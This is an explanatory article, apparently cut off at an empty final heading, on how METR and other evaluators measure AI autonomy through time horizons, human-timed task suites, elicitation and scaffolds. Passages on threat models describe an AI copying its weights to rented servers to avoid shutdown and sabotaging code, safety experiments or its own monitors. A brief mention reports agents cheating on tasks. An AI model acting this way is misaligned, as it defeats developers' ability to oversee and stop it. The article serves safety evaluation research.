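# How independent evaluators such as METR measure the autonomous abilities of AI systems

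## What independent evaluators measure, and why autonomy matters

An independent evaluator is an organisation outside an AI developer that tests the developer's models or examines its safety claims. Some evaluators test what information a model can provide, for instance whether it could help someone make a biological weapon. Others measure autonomy, which is how much work an AI system can finish without a person correcting it or telling it what to do next. The best-known measurements of autonomy come from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, whose name is short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research.

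Since March 2025 METR has expressed autonomy as a length of time. It pays skilled people to do a collection of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long each task takes them. It then gives the same tasks to an AI system and estimates the system's 50% time horizon, which is the task length at which it would succeed half the time. If a system has a ten-hour horizon, METR predicts that it has an even chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person ten hours.

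The ten hours are how long the task would take a person, which METR uses as a measure of difficulty, not how long the AI system runs. People often confuse the two, so METR addresses the mistake in the first of the frequently asked questions in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the web page where it keeps its figures. AI systems are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, largely because they take fewer actions. They often write a program in one go and have less to look up. A system can also run for a long time without having a long horizon. If it solved a thousand separate maths problems that would each take a person an hour, METR would count that as doing a one-hour task a thousand times. METR uses "long task" to mean work that can't easily be split among many people, such as debugging a complex system where each repair exposes a new fault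 that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier repairs.

A model's time horizon is the task length at which it has even odds of success, so a model with a ten-hour horizon will fail some much shorter tasks and complete some longer ones. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, a page that republishes the figures, describes them more loosely, in terms of the longest task that a model can complete.

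### One attempt at a task

A language model on its own only produces text. To have it carry out tasks, an evaluator connects it to a scaffold, software that gives the model tools, returns the tools' results to it and manages this loop. The model and scaffold together make an agent, a system that can take many steps towards a goal.

One of METR's tasks, which takes a human specialist about eight hours, is to speed up a Python program by moving its calculations onto a graphics processor. The agent starts in an isolated computing environment that contains the slow program and any accompanying files. The scaffold sends the model the written instructions and a description of the tools, one of which might let it run commands on the machine. The model replies with a command, perhaps one that lists the files. The model can't run the command itself, so the scaffold extracts it from the reply, runs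 it, adds the output to the record of the attempt and sends the record back. The model can then send a command to display the program. A few rounds later, it may write a first version for the graphics processor, run it, get an error message and try to find the cause.

The loop can repeat hundreds of times, and nobody answers questions or offers hints along the way. It stops when the model submits its work, runs out of time, or uses up its token budget, which is the amount of text it may read and write during one attempt. A scoring program then checks the result. For a task like this one, it must confirm that the new program still gives the right answers and runs fast enough.

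METR runs six independent attempts at every task, or roughly 1,000 attempts per model. These should in theory take about a day, but METR allows at least one to two weeks because the infrastructure breaks, some tasks turn out to need repair, and reviewers have to check suspicious attempts to see whether the agent passed by using a trick.

A scaffold that hides an error message, or cuts off a long output at the wrong place, can make a capable model fail, and no one could tell why from the score alone. METR therefore first tries each model on a small set of practice tasks and picks a scaffold that suits it. The candidates range from simple general-purpose loops to coding products that developers sell, such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Every published horizon therefore measures a model and a scaffold together.

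### Three routes to harm

Fixing slow programs is harmless, but evaluators care about it because it suggests what else an AI system could do. METR describes its purpose as finding out whether the developers of the most advanced agents are on track to lose control of them. In comments on the US government's AI action plan in March 2025, METR named three abilities that would increase the risks from AI systems: long-horizon autonomy, automated AI research and development, and the subversion of control. Each could lead to harm in a different way.

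The first story is about a model that acquires resources and copies itself. A model is a very large file of numbers. If an agent could copy this file onto rented servers, earn or steal the money to pay for them, and keep the copies running, its developer could not shut it down. Most of the individual steps are ordinary work for a competent system administrator, who opens accounts, configures machines and moves large files every week. It is much harder to do all the steps in sequence, without help, and recover each time one fails. Long tasks are meant to test this ability.

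Automated AI research could do harm even if no model ever disobeyed anyone. If AI systems speed up the work of building better AI systems, the better systems may speed it up further. Suppose one generation of models takes a year to develop and each generation halves the time needed for the next. The following generations would take six months, three months, six weeks and so on, and any number of generations would take less than two years in total. Safety testing and lawmaking don't get faster on the same schedule. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argued that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, within a year. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but was giving a personal opinion. Her conclusion depends heavily on whether the acceleration compounds. Research also needs experiments,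 which need computing power. If the supply of chips limits progress, faster programming will speed up research much less than the halving example suggests.

In the third story, an agent does harm inside the company that developed it. AI companies use agents in their own work, including agents built on unreleased models. Such an agent could plant a flaw in important code, spoil the results of a safety experiment or weaken the software that monitors it. Testing the model only at public release would be too late, because the company would already have been relying on it for some time. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered this danger in a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. In the same period, a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring agents and, METR reported, found several new vulnerabilities.

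A model's time horizon helps show whether it could do any of this, but not whether it would. A low result is therefore more informative than a high one. A model that cannot complete an afternoon's engineering work is not going to run a covert operation for a month, whatever its inclinations, but a model that can complete that work may or may not be safe. Following this logic, METR concentrated at first on what agents can do. More recently, it has also studied whether they might take actions that no human intended, and whether anyone would notice and be able to stop them.

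### The evaluators and their money

Beth Barnes, METR's founder and chief executive, previously worked at OpenAI on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act as people intend. Barnes left in 2022 to start an evaluation team, ARC Evals, inside the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit associated with the researcher Paul Christiano. The team became a separate nonprofit in December 2023 and took the name METR.

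Donations pay for nearly all of METR's work. Its listed donors include the Audacious Project (a funding initiative housed at TED), Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation, The Pew Charitable Trusts and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street. METR also receives some government money from the UK's AI Security Institute and from a small contract to give the European AI Office technical help. It has not accepted funding from AI companies, and it turns down donations from employees of frontier developers.

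Developers don't pay METR for its assessments, but they do give it a lot of free use of their models. They provide tokens, the units of text by which they charge for model use, and METR uses them for its own research and engineering as well as for evaluations. This saves METR money, and developers also decide whether it gets access to unreleased models. Critics and defenders of the arrangement disagree about how independent this leaves METR.

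The UK AI Security Institute is a government body that tests advanced models and publishes research on their risks. It also develops Inspect, a free software framework for running evaluations, which replaced METR's own system in January 2026 (METR, 2026). The institute's American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology and works with developers on voluntary testing. Apollo Research, in London, specialises in testing models for deception. Its staff build situations in which a model could gain something by misleading the people in charge of it, and observe what the model does.

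Epoch AI researches trends in AI, such as computing power and benchmark scores, more than it tests individual releases. Its funding is a useful comparison with METR's. Grants and donations cover most of its budget, but it also takes money from large AI companies, including Google, and it worked with OpenAI to create a mathematics benchmark.

### What a developer lets an evaluator see

How much an evaluator can learn depends on what the developer shares with it, and the minimum is the access every customer has. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) used public models for METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Public access lets outsiders run their own tests on the same models, but the results come after release, sometimes well after, and some never come. In May 2026, METR's list of recent models without a published time horizon included GPT-5.5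 and Claude Opus 4.7.

Pre-release access lets an evaluator test a model before launch, while the findings might still change the developer's plans. METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max before its release in November 2025, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2025). This access requires secrecy, so under the rules in METR's *How We Protect Confidential Information* (2026), only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they discuss it by codename.

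Neither arrangement lets an evaluator see how a company uses its agents internally or how well it monitors them, which are the facts that matter most for the sabotage story. Learning them requires access to internal data and staff, and the depth of that access varies a great deal. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had one internal company document to work from in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, and they called their review relatively lightweight. For a review of another Anthropic report a year earlier, METR (2025) had unredacted internal material, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. The participants in the 2026 pilot gave more technical access by opening up their most capable internal models.

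The deepest access so far dates from October 2026, when Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to its employees'. EconoTimes reported in *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) that the team had six people, with company equipment and desks in Anthropic's offices. Anthropic kept the right to require that certain sensitive findings be redacted.

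### Why hours and not percentages

Most tests of AI models produce a percentage. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or problems, and a model that solves 70 out of 100 scores 70%. This works well enough for comparing two models in the same week, but it's little use for deciding whether a model is safe to release, because interpreting the score requires a close knowledge of the questions. Once the best models approach 100%, researchers write a harder benchmark, on which the same models may score 10%. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) proposed the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* because AI systems were advancing quickly on benchmarks while the real-world meaning of the scores remained unclear.

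Measuring AI ability in hours of human work puts weak and strong models on a single scale, in a unit that officials and executives already use for planning. A company's safety staff can estimate how long a skilled person would need to set up a self-sustaining copy of a model, and compare that with the length of task the model can complete, known as its time horizon. If the model can only complete tasks that take a person a few minutes, and the setup would take several weeks, there's time to prepare. If the horizon keeps growing at a steady rate, staff can also estimate how much time, which they couldn't do from scores on unrelated benchmarks. The statistician William Fithian, who re-analysed METR's data, also credits the measure with expressing AI ability in "interpretable units", but in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) he recommends reading the horizons together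 with plots that show how closely human time tracks difficulty for an AI system.

Hours are a familiar unit, but they can also mislead readers, because the time a task takes depends on who does it. METR times professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. They have about five years' relevant experience on average, but they have never seen the code before and have no colleague to ask. METR therefore compares its two-hour task to two hours of work by a new hire or a freelancer. An engineer who had maintained the same program for years might finish much sooner, so a manager who pictures that engineer when reading "two hours" will overestimate the model's abilities.

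## From pass-or-fail tests of autonomy to tasks timed on people (2022–2024)

ARC Evals, the team that later became METR, first tested whether early versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude could acquire resources, copy themselves and cope with unfamiliar problems. It called this ability autonomous replication and adaptation.

*Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023) was the team's first public report on this work. The researchers built four simple agents out of GPT-4 and Claude and gave them 12 tasks. One of the easiest was to search a computer's files for a password. Harder ones included setting up an open-source language model on a new server and carrying out a phishing attack to get a particular person's login details. The agents completed only the easiest tasks, though they made some progress on the harder ones.

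The results were reassuring about the agents of 2023, but the team warned that they gave no assurance about later ones. The next generation of models might be trained with a hundred times as much effective computing power, and the researchers thought someone would have to test those models partway through training to be confident about them. They also expected that training the existing models further could produce much better agents. *ARC Evals new report*, the post announcing the results, described the work as a pilot study.

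A company deciding whether to train or release its next model needs to know how far the current one is from being dangerous. A list of passes and failures doesn't show this. Suppose one model passes four of 12 tasks and its successor passes six. The two extra tasks may be barely harder than the first four or much harder, and the next model may pass the remaining six, or models may keep failing them for years. Pass-or-fail scoring also doesn't record near misses. An agent that sets up a server correctly but gets the last command wrong receives the same fail as an agent that never finds the server.

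In a late 2024 talk, *METR Updates & Research Directions*, Beth Barnes said METR instead wanted a scale with evenly spaced ticks, so that it could measure the jump from one model to the next and estimate how many more such jumps would bring a model to the level where it needed stronger safeguards. Even spacing would also help set safety margins. If better scaffolding typically raises a score by a certain amount, a company can set its threshold that much lower, in case someone steals the model and works harder to improve its performance than the evaluators did.

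The UK AI Security Institute returned to self-replication in 2025 with *RepliBench*, a much larger set of tests containing 86 tasks in 20 families. The tasks cover four abilities that the institute's researchers decided an agent would need: getting hold of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the model), obtaining money or computing power, installing copies on new machines, and keeping those copies running when people try to shut them down. The researchers tested five leading models and concluded that none was a credible threat, although the models could already do many of the parts. For example, they could rent computers from cloud providers, but they struggled with identity checks and with keeping copies running.

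The AI Security Institute's *RepliBench* reports that in 15 of the 20 task families, the best model had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries at a task. On the hardest versions, this was true of only nine families. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that on 11 of the 20 evaluations, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, but by summer 2025 two models had passed 60%.

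A model that can't do the parts tested by the institute probably can't do the whole task. Passing every test doesn't show that a model can do the whole task, because it might still fail to do the parts in sequence, undetected, against real defences. The scores are also still percentages, so nobody can tell whether the remaining 40 points represent a month of progress or several years.

### Tasks with a human time attached

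METR's solution was to rate each task by how long a person needs to complete it. The researcher Richard Ngo had similarly proposed in 2023 to rate an AI system by the length of time over which it outperforms most human experts.

By early 2025 METR had timings for three task suites, which are fixed collections of tasks with their own environments, instructions and scoring rules. A revised version of *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), the paper that introduced the time horizon, used 170 tasks from these suites.

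| Suite | Tasks used | Time a person needs | Kind of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWAA | 66 | 1 to 30 seconds | Single steps in a software developer's day |
| HCAST | 97 | 1 minute to 30 hours | Software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity, general reasoning |
| RE-Bench | 7 | 8 hours, by design | Machine-learning research engineering |

HCAST, short for Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks, supplies most of the range. Each task has written instructions, often only a sentence or two, any starting files, and a program that scores the result between 0 and 1. In one task, which takes a person 56 minutes, the agent receives files that show the same data in two formats. It has to infer the conversion rules and write a Python script that applies them. Easier tasks include looking up a fact on Wikipedia, and harder ones include fixing a subtle bug in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning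 library.

Benchmark writers often pick questions that current models get wrong, which makes the models look worse compared with people than they are. HCAST instead uses mostly realistic tasks that a professional with a few years' experience should be able to do. METR keeps most of the tasks private so that developers don't train models on them, accidentally or deliberately.

GPT-2 and GPT-3 were too weak for HCAST, so METR wrote SWAA (Software Atomic Actions) to measure older models. Its tasks are multiple-choice questions and short completions. One task is to pick, from the names of four files, the one most likely to contain a password, and the right choice is a file called "credentials". METR wrote 71 tasks without running any model on them, to avoid favouring or disadvantaging the models even unintentionally. It then dropped those that more than one person had failed, which left 66.

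Choosing a file name hardly tests autonomy, yet any trend that reaches back to GPT-2 depends on combining such questions with real projects. Most SWAA tasks take a person under 15 seconds and most HCAST tasks take more than four minutes, with few tasks in between. Kwa and colleagues also found a jump in success rates between the two suites.

RE-Bench, or Research Engineering Bench, has only seven tasks, but each is a substantial piece of machine-learning work. Neev Parikh, a researcher at METR, explained the design in *Can AIs do AI R&D?*, a December 2024 episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. METR wanted tasks on which a newcomer could make some progress quickly and an expert would still have room to improve after eight hours. It also wanted to prevent models from reproducing solutions they had seen in training. One task is therefore to build a language model without division or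 exponentiation, an artificial restriction that no tutorial covers.

In another task, the agent receives a script that fine-tunes a language model (trains an existing model further) and has to make the script run faster without changing what it does. The original script scores 0, and the reference solution, which the task's author has usually spent several days on, scores 1. METR scores the logarithm of the running time, so cutting the time by a given proportion always adds the same amount to the score. If the original took eight minutes and the reference solution took two, a four-minute version would score 0.5. Exceptional solutions can score above 1.

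### People and agents on RE-Bench

Because RE-Bench gives partial credit, METR could compare people with agents at different time budgets. In 2024, the best AI systems scored four times as high as human experts with two hours, but the experts scored twice as high with 32 hours, according to *Technical Performance*, part of the annual AI Index from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI.

People got little done in the first two hours because they were reading the code and researching the problem. Agents wrote and ran a first solution within minutes and often improved it within 15 minutes. But they then tended to get stuck on variations of their first idea, while the people began to benefit from their early reading. According to the host of The Cognitive Revolution, leading models ranked between the 10th and 40th percentiles of the human experts over eight hours.

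The agents' scores also depended on how METR divided their time. METR could give an agent one eight-hour attempt, or give it 16 separate half-hour attempts and keep the best, a method known as best-of-k. Best-of-k improved the results a lot, particularly for the newer version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In *METR Updates & Research Directions*, Barnes was unsure whether this was a fair comparison. Restarting does almost no harm in an isolated test environment, where a clear score identifies the best attempt. In a company, a failed attempt might damage something that other people depend on, and there is often no score for choosing the best one. Barnes expected further training to eventually bring a single long attempt up to the best-of-k level on tasks that are easy to restart and score.

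METR let the human experts use AI tools on RE-Bench, which may have raised their scores.

The 2024 result is now badly out of date. For its time-horizon work, METR counts a RE-Bench attempt as a success if it reaches the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours. The newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet succeeded in 9% of its attempts, GPT-5 in 38% and Claude Opus 4.6 in 97%, according to Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench*, which draws on METR's published records. Seven tasks are too few to rank models precisely, and progress was uneven. GPT-5.3-Codex, whose time horizon METR published on the same day as Opus 4.6's, succeeded in only 25% of its attempts. The lab also doesn't explain how it treated attempts in which an agent cheated, so the 97% may be too high. Even so, people no longer reliably outperform AI agents at eight hours.

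More recent comparisons involve much longer projects. In April 2026 METR reported early results from the MirrorCode benchmark, on which agents completed some coding tasks that would take a person weeks. METR's *June 2026 Progress Report* (2026) added that agents complete software projects that would take experts days or weeks, provided that progress is easy to check, as it is when they reimplement an existing program or look for security flaws.

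### How METR times a task

METR calls a timed human attempt a baseline, and the person who makes it a baseliner. For HCAST, it hires professionals from the task's field, most of whom attended one of the world's top 100 universities. RE-Bench needed more specialised people, so METR recruited from its professional contacts, students in leading PhD programmes, and applicants for its own engineering jobs who had already passed several rounds of selection. It gave each person a task that suited their background, and most did only one. Qualified people who will take on a task are harder to find for longer tasks.

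An HCAST baseliner works in the same computing environment as the agent and generally gets the same instructions. METR doesn't allow AI tools, and it records the baseliner's screen and voice so that reviewers can check for cheating. The baseliner knows what score to aim for and tries to reach it as fast as possible. METR pays for up to eight hours on a task and adds bonuses for succeeding and for finishing faster than other baseliners.

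On RE-Bench, METR gives baseliners eight hours to get the best score they can, so it rates every task at eight hours. METR's usual set-up can add anything from a few seconds to tens of seconds to a measurement, which is too much for SWAA, where a question can take two seconds to answer. METR therefore had its own employees answer the SWAA questions in a web application built for the purpose. Its timer started after they had read the general instructions and stopped when they chose an answer.

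METR then removes the failed attempts, along with any in which the baseliner broke the rules. For the HCAST tasks in the 2025 paper, this left 286 successful baselines out of about 460 attempts.

The last step is to combine the successful times, for which METR uses the geometric mean. Suppose three people complete a task, one in half an hour, one in two hours and one in eight hours. The ordinary average is three and a half hours, most of which comes from the slowest person. To find the geometric mean, METR would multiply the three times together and take the cube root:

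(0.5 × 2 × 8)^(1/3) = 8^(1/3) = 2

The task would get a rating of two hours, because the slowest person took four times as long as that and the fastest took a quarter as long, so they balance out. The geometric mean suits human times because they differ by multiples more than by a fixed number of minutes, in a roughly log-normal distribution. Kwa and colleagues report that it also predicts models' success better than the ordinary average does.

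Some tasks had no successful baseline to average. Someone had completed each task at least once, which showed that it was possible, but many of these attempts were by METR's own staff or under looser conditions. Researchers therefore estimated the time for 21 of the 97 HCAST tasks, based on how long people had taken when checking that the task worked and on the measured times for similar tasks.

Estimates take less work to get than baselines, and other evaluators use them more. The AI Security Institute used experts' estimates to sort its software tasks by length. It found that the best models' success rate on tasks of an hour or more rose from under 5% in late 2023 to over 40% by mid-2025. But experts' estimates can be far off. Kwa and colleagues had their baseliners try problems from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug reports from open-source software that comes with time estimates.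 The easiest problems took the baseliners longer than estimated, partly because the estimates were for an engineer who had already spent a few hours getting to know the code. Any such error carries over into time horizons based on the estimates.

### Doubts about the human times

METR measured how much unfamiliarity with the code slows its baseliners, using five real issues from one of its own software projects. The project's maintainers had already fixed them, and METR asked outside baseliners to do the same. The outsiders took five to 18 times as long. One issue, a plotting script that stopped because it couldn't find a file, took a maintainer five minutes and an outsider 81. Another took a maintainer 20 minutes and an outsider 113, and the outsider's fix still needed changes before METR could use it.

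METR also gave the issues to three AI agents. The agents did worse than the maintainers' times would predict, but their results were consistent with the outsiders' times. This supports METR's use of outsiders, since an agent also starts a task without knowing its history. The evidence is weak, though, because there were only five issues and the agents failed most of them completely. METR accepts that an expert doing equivalent work in their own job would probably take less time than its estimates.

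People also took longer because they had to read the instructions and work out how to submit an answer. METR's staff watched 50 of the recordings and found that this took up between a quarter and three quarters of people's time on tasks of five to 15 minutes.

Another worry is that people who are paid for their time have a reason to work slowly, which would lead METR to overestimate the length of its tasks and make the models look more capable. METR offers speed bonuses to prevent this, though they may do little to motivate someone who doesn't expect to beat the other baseliners. Kwa and colleagues instead noticed people quitting too early, because a baseliner who was struggling could earn more by making a quick guess or giving up and moving on to a task with better prospects. Quitting early shows up in the data as a failed attempt rather than a slow one.

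The most serious problem is how METR treats those failures. Suppose five people try a task. Two finish in three hours, and the other three would each need 12 hours but stop at eight. METR averages only the two successes and rates the task at three hours, although most of the people needed far longer. The bias is largest on the longest tasks, where often fewer than half the baseliners succeed. A model that completes one of these tasks gets credit for less work than it has done.

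Kwa and colleagues acknowledge the bias and give two reasons for dropping the failures anyway. First, to include them properly, METR would have to estimate how the chance of success on each task grows with time, which would require far more attempts than it could practically collect. Second, many of the failures seemed to have causes that don't apply to a model. Some people lacked the expertise a task required, and others gave up for no clear reason, perhaps because they were bored or interrupted. The second reason doesn't cover every failure, though. If a task requires a lucky guess, for example, people and models will fail it for the same reason, and leaving out the unlucky people makes the task look easier than it is.

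When the researchers counted failures and calculated a time horizon for the baseliners in the same way as for a model, they got about an hour and a half, even though METR had been willing to pay for eight hours' work. OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, had a horizon of about 110 minutes, which put it ahead of the professionals on this measure. The researchers consider the human figure artificially low because so many people gave up for reasons to do with pay, and they don't treat it as comparable with a model's horizon.

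Together, these errors compress the scale, because reading time inflates the ratings of short tasks the most and dropping failures shortens the ratings of long tasks the most. A model that advances from tasks rated at ten minutes to tasks rated at ten hours has therefore probably improved by more than the ratings imply.

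## Elicitation: checking that a low score reflects the model's limit (2023 onwards)

Timing people shows how hard a task is. To measure a model, METR also needs the model's best attempt. A model may fail a task it could have done because it ran out of tokens or refused to try. Elicitation is the work of finding the scaffold, prompts, budget and settings that bring out a model's full ability.

Poor elicitation does the most harm when a company relies on a low score to argue that a model is safe. Suppose evaluators find that a model can't copy itself onto a rented server, and the company releases it partly for that reason. If the model failed because of a clumsy scaffold, the finding holds only until a user writes a better scaffold. Someone who steals the weights can also retrain the model. Neither needs a budget close to the developer's. In 2023, Epoch AI's *AI capabilities can be significantly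 improved without expensive retraining* reported that some improvements made after training raised performance as much as using 5 to 20 times more training compute would, at less than 1% of the cost.

### METR's guidelines of March 2024

METR (2024) wrote example guidelines for estimating what a model could do after other people had made a moderate effort to improve it. METR was concerned about thieves, inventive users and dishonest developers. A developer could adjust a model so that it failed an evaluation's particular tasks but kept most of the relevant ability. This is harder to get away with if the evaluators actively try to raise the model's score.

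Under the guidelines, evaluators give the model decent tools and at least basic training in following instructions and using those tools. They then read the records of its failures and sort the failures by how easy they would be to fix.

A spurious failure comes from the test set-up, or from a flaw that a little training or a small change to the scaffold would remove. The fix for such a failure works on nearly every task. If a bug cuts off the end of the instructions, for example, the model's failure is no evidence about its ability. METR also counts ethical refusals as spurious, such as declining to build a phishing site, because the model may be able to do the task and a small amount of fine-tuning would probably remove the refusal.

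A real failure has no obvious remedy. The model might misunderstand a difficult technical idea, or be unable to use something it read earlier in the attempt. METR has a separate category, tradeoffs, for failures that are easy to fix on one task but whose fix may hurt performance on others. For example, an agent that checks every step may run out of tokens before it finishes. Telling it to check less would fix that failure but let errors through on other tasks.

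Evaluators should repair spurious failures, even in the final test. They can rerun the task, continue from the point where it broke down, or count the attempt as a success. They should try to overcome real failures during their preparations but leave any that occur in the final test uncorrected, because fixing the model's mistakes at that stage would measure their own ability instead of the model's.

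METR suggests recognising a spurious bad habit by asking whether an attentive person with no expertise in the subject could spot and correct it, and whether the mistakes mostly go in the same direction. A line in the prompt may correct a model that always assumes tasks are easier than they are, but no single instruction will help a model that guesses too low on some tasks and too high on others, because it is bad at judging difficulty.

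METR hadn't yet run a full evaluation this way or tested whether the categories behave as it expected. It called its recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only".

### The GPT-4 experiment

METR (2024) tried to measure how much performance someone could gain by working on a finished model, using 195 fairly easy tasks that included programming puzzles, faulty servers to repair and questions from public benchmarks. METR had not used these tasks to develop its scaffolds.

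METR first tested a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had trained only to predict text. With a simple scaffold and an example of how an agent behaves, it completed 5% of the tasks. The June 2023 release, which OpenAI had also trained to follow instructions and call tools, completed 30% with the same scaffold. That gain was about as large as the one from replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in METR's best agent.

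METR then put considerable effort into improving the scaffold, adding tools for browsing, editing files and structured reasoning. In the most elaborate version, the model proposed eight possible actions at every step, and a second model, trained on 8,947 human ratings, picked the best. This agent completed 38% of the tasks, up from 30%, but the rise was not statistically significant because each figure had a margin of error of about six points.

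METR tentatively concluded that evaluators must not test a raw model, and that once a developer has competently trained a model to act as an agent, outsiders can't easily make it dramatically better. The experiment supports the first conclusion better than the second. METR could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's restricted service, whereas someone who stole the weights could retrain it without those restrictions. The tasks also weren't especially dangerous, and OpenAI may have left more room for improvement on dangerous ones. However, METR had spent only a day or two on prompts for the raw model, so the jump from 5% to 30% may overstate the improvement.

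The experiment also showed how easily a set-up can lower a model's score. METR tried two popular open-source scaffolds, AutoGPT and a version of ReAct built with the LangChain library, with the same model. Both did noticeably worse than METR's simplest agent.

### How METR prepares a model now

METR first gets access to the model and learns how it behaves. With an unreleased model, staff have to set up access controls and debug unfamiliar behaviour in the developer's interface. With an open-weight model, they have to find a hosting company that runs it correctly and keeps no data, because most of METR's tasks are private, as METR explains on its time-horizon page.

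METR staff tune the set-up on a group of practice tasks called the development set, then measure the model on a separate, larger test set. They use separate tasks because a change that raises the development score may not help the model with anything else. For example, if a model fails two development tasks because it misreads dates, staff might add a reminder about date formats to the prompt. The development score would go up, but the model may be no better at other tasks. If the development score ends up much higher than the test score, staff have probably fitted the set-up to the practice tasks.

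Much of this tuning consists of choosing a scaffold. ReAct, the simplest of METR's usual scaffolds, is the basic loop of actions and results. In Triframe, one copy of the model gives advice before each action, several others propose actions, and further copies compare and rate the proposals. The scaffold then carries out the highest-rated one. OpenAI's Codex is a simple loop like ReAct with a better file editor. Anthropic's Claude Code can also start helper agents to search through code or plan the next steps. Both products come with much longer instructions than METR's scaffolds, including advice to keep a to-do list.

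METR then runs each test task six times, because an agent can succeed once and fail the next time with the same instructions. Some variation is normal, but wild variation can point to a fault in the task. In its 2024 guidelines, METR gave the example of an agent that scores 0, 9, 1, 2, 0 and 8 out of ten. The cause might be that the instructions have two reasonable interpretations, that the environment sometimes crashes, or that a lucky guess can earn a high score.

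After the runs, METR checks whether the agent had enough tokens. It recalculates the score for a range of smaller budgets, counting any attempt still unfinished at each budget as a failure. If the score levels off well before the actual limit, a larger budget probably wouldn't have helped. A sudden rise just before the limit suggests that the agent was rushing to submit work before its tokens ran out.

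The one to two weeks that METR allows for an evaluation may be too short. In 2024, METR had about ten days with o1, OpenAI's early reasoning model. Small changes to the scaffold produced large gains, many of the remaining failures looked fixable, and METR could not confidently put an upper limit on what the model could do. Kwa and colleagues later reported that METR had spent two to three engineer-weeks eliciting o1's abilities. *The Elicitation Game*, a 2025 conference paper that compares methods for finding hidden abilities, notes that people have sometimes found such abilities long after a model's release.

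The model can also change after evaluators have tested it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and later received a newer one. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported in May 2026 that the newer version was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated attacks on company networks.

### How much the scaffold matters

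When METR replaced Vivaria, its own evaluation software, with AISI's Inspect, it ran the same tasks on five models in both systems. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* gives these 50% time horizons, in minutes:

| Model | Vivaria | Inspect |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 |
| o3 | 94 | 78 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 | 164 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 270 |

METR compared the models' success rates task by task and found a statistically significant difference for only two, GPT-4o and o3, which both did better under Vivaria. It took this as reasonable evidence that the two were somewhat sensitive to the scaffold and its prompts. Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon differed by more minutes and was lower under Vivaria, but that difference could have been due to chance. When METR repeated the comparison on its enlarged task suite with GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3, no horizon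 differed by more than three minutes. The change of software therefore had some effect, but not enough to change the overall findings.

Sceptics argued that METR's plain scaffolds might make OpenAI's and Anthropic's models look weaker than they are, because both companies have put a great deal of work into their own scaffolds, Codex and Claude Code. METR (2026) tested this in February by running GPT-5 in Codex and Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and comparing the results with those it already had from Triframe and ReAct. To allow for chance, it recalculated the time horizons many times on random resamples of the data. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the resamples, which is practically a tie. Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%, so Triframe may be the better scaffold for GPT-5, though neither difference was statistically significant.

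Judging by the records, the products may have gained so little because people normally use them interactively and step in when something goes wrong, which nobody does in METR's tasks. GPT-5 in Codex often finished by offering to do more if the user wanted, although there was no user. In one attempt, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code wrote a four-step plan, found at the fourth step that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway. METR thought that better prompts, such as encouragement not to give up early, might bring moderate gains. METR had also tested the general GPT-5 instead of GPT-5-Codex, the version OpenAI made for that scaffold. It doubted that this version would have more than doubled the horizon, but missing a doubling would still be a large error in a safety argument.

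Other researchers have found much larger effects. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) tested three scaffolds with five models on GAIA, a benchmark of general assistant tasks that involve web browsing and reading files. On the harder of two levels, the gap between the best and worst scaffold for Claude Opus 4.7 was 28 percentage points when attempts spoiled by a software defect were excluded, and 14 points when they were included. Starace had expected stronger models to depend less on the scaffold, but at this level Opus gained more from the structured scaffolds than Anthropic's smaller models did. For GPT-5.5, the gap was only 6 points.

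Starace's simplest scaffold also had different tools, with a browser in place of a search service, so it is unclear how much of the 28 points came from the tools and how much from the way the scaffold organised the work. METR's choice of pairings also helps explain its narrower differences. Its preliminary tests suggest that Opus 4.5 does better in ReAct and GPT-5 in Triframe, and its comparison started from those pairings. Starace ran every model in every scaffold, including scaffolds that suited the model poorly.

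A model can be nearly useless in a scaffold that doesn't suit it. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), researchers wanted a scaffold that worked with models from several companies and chose the open-source OpenClaw. In a pilot, GPT-5.3 Codex couldn't use it effectively, so they switched to Claude Opus 4.8. GPT-5.3 Codex's results would have mostly reflected its trouble with OpenClaw rather than its ability to do research. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers that evaluate AI, argues that if researchers don't explain how they elicited a model's ability, their claim about that ability is only a claim about one test configuration.

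### How much the token budget matters

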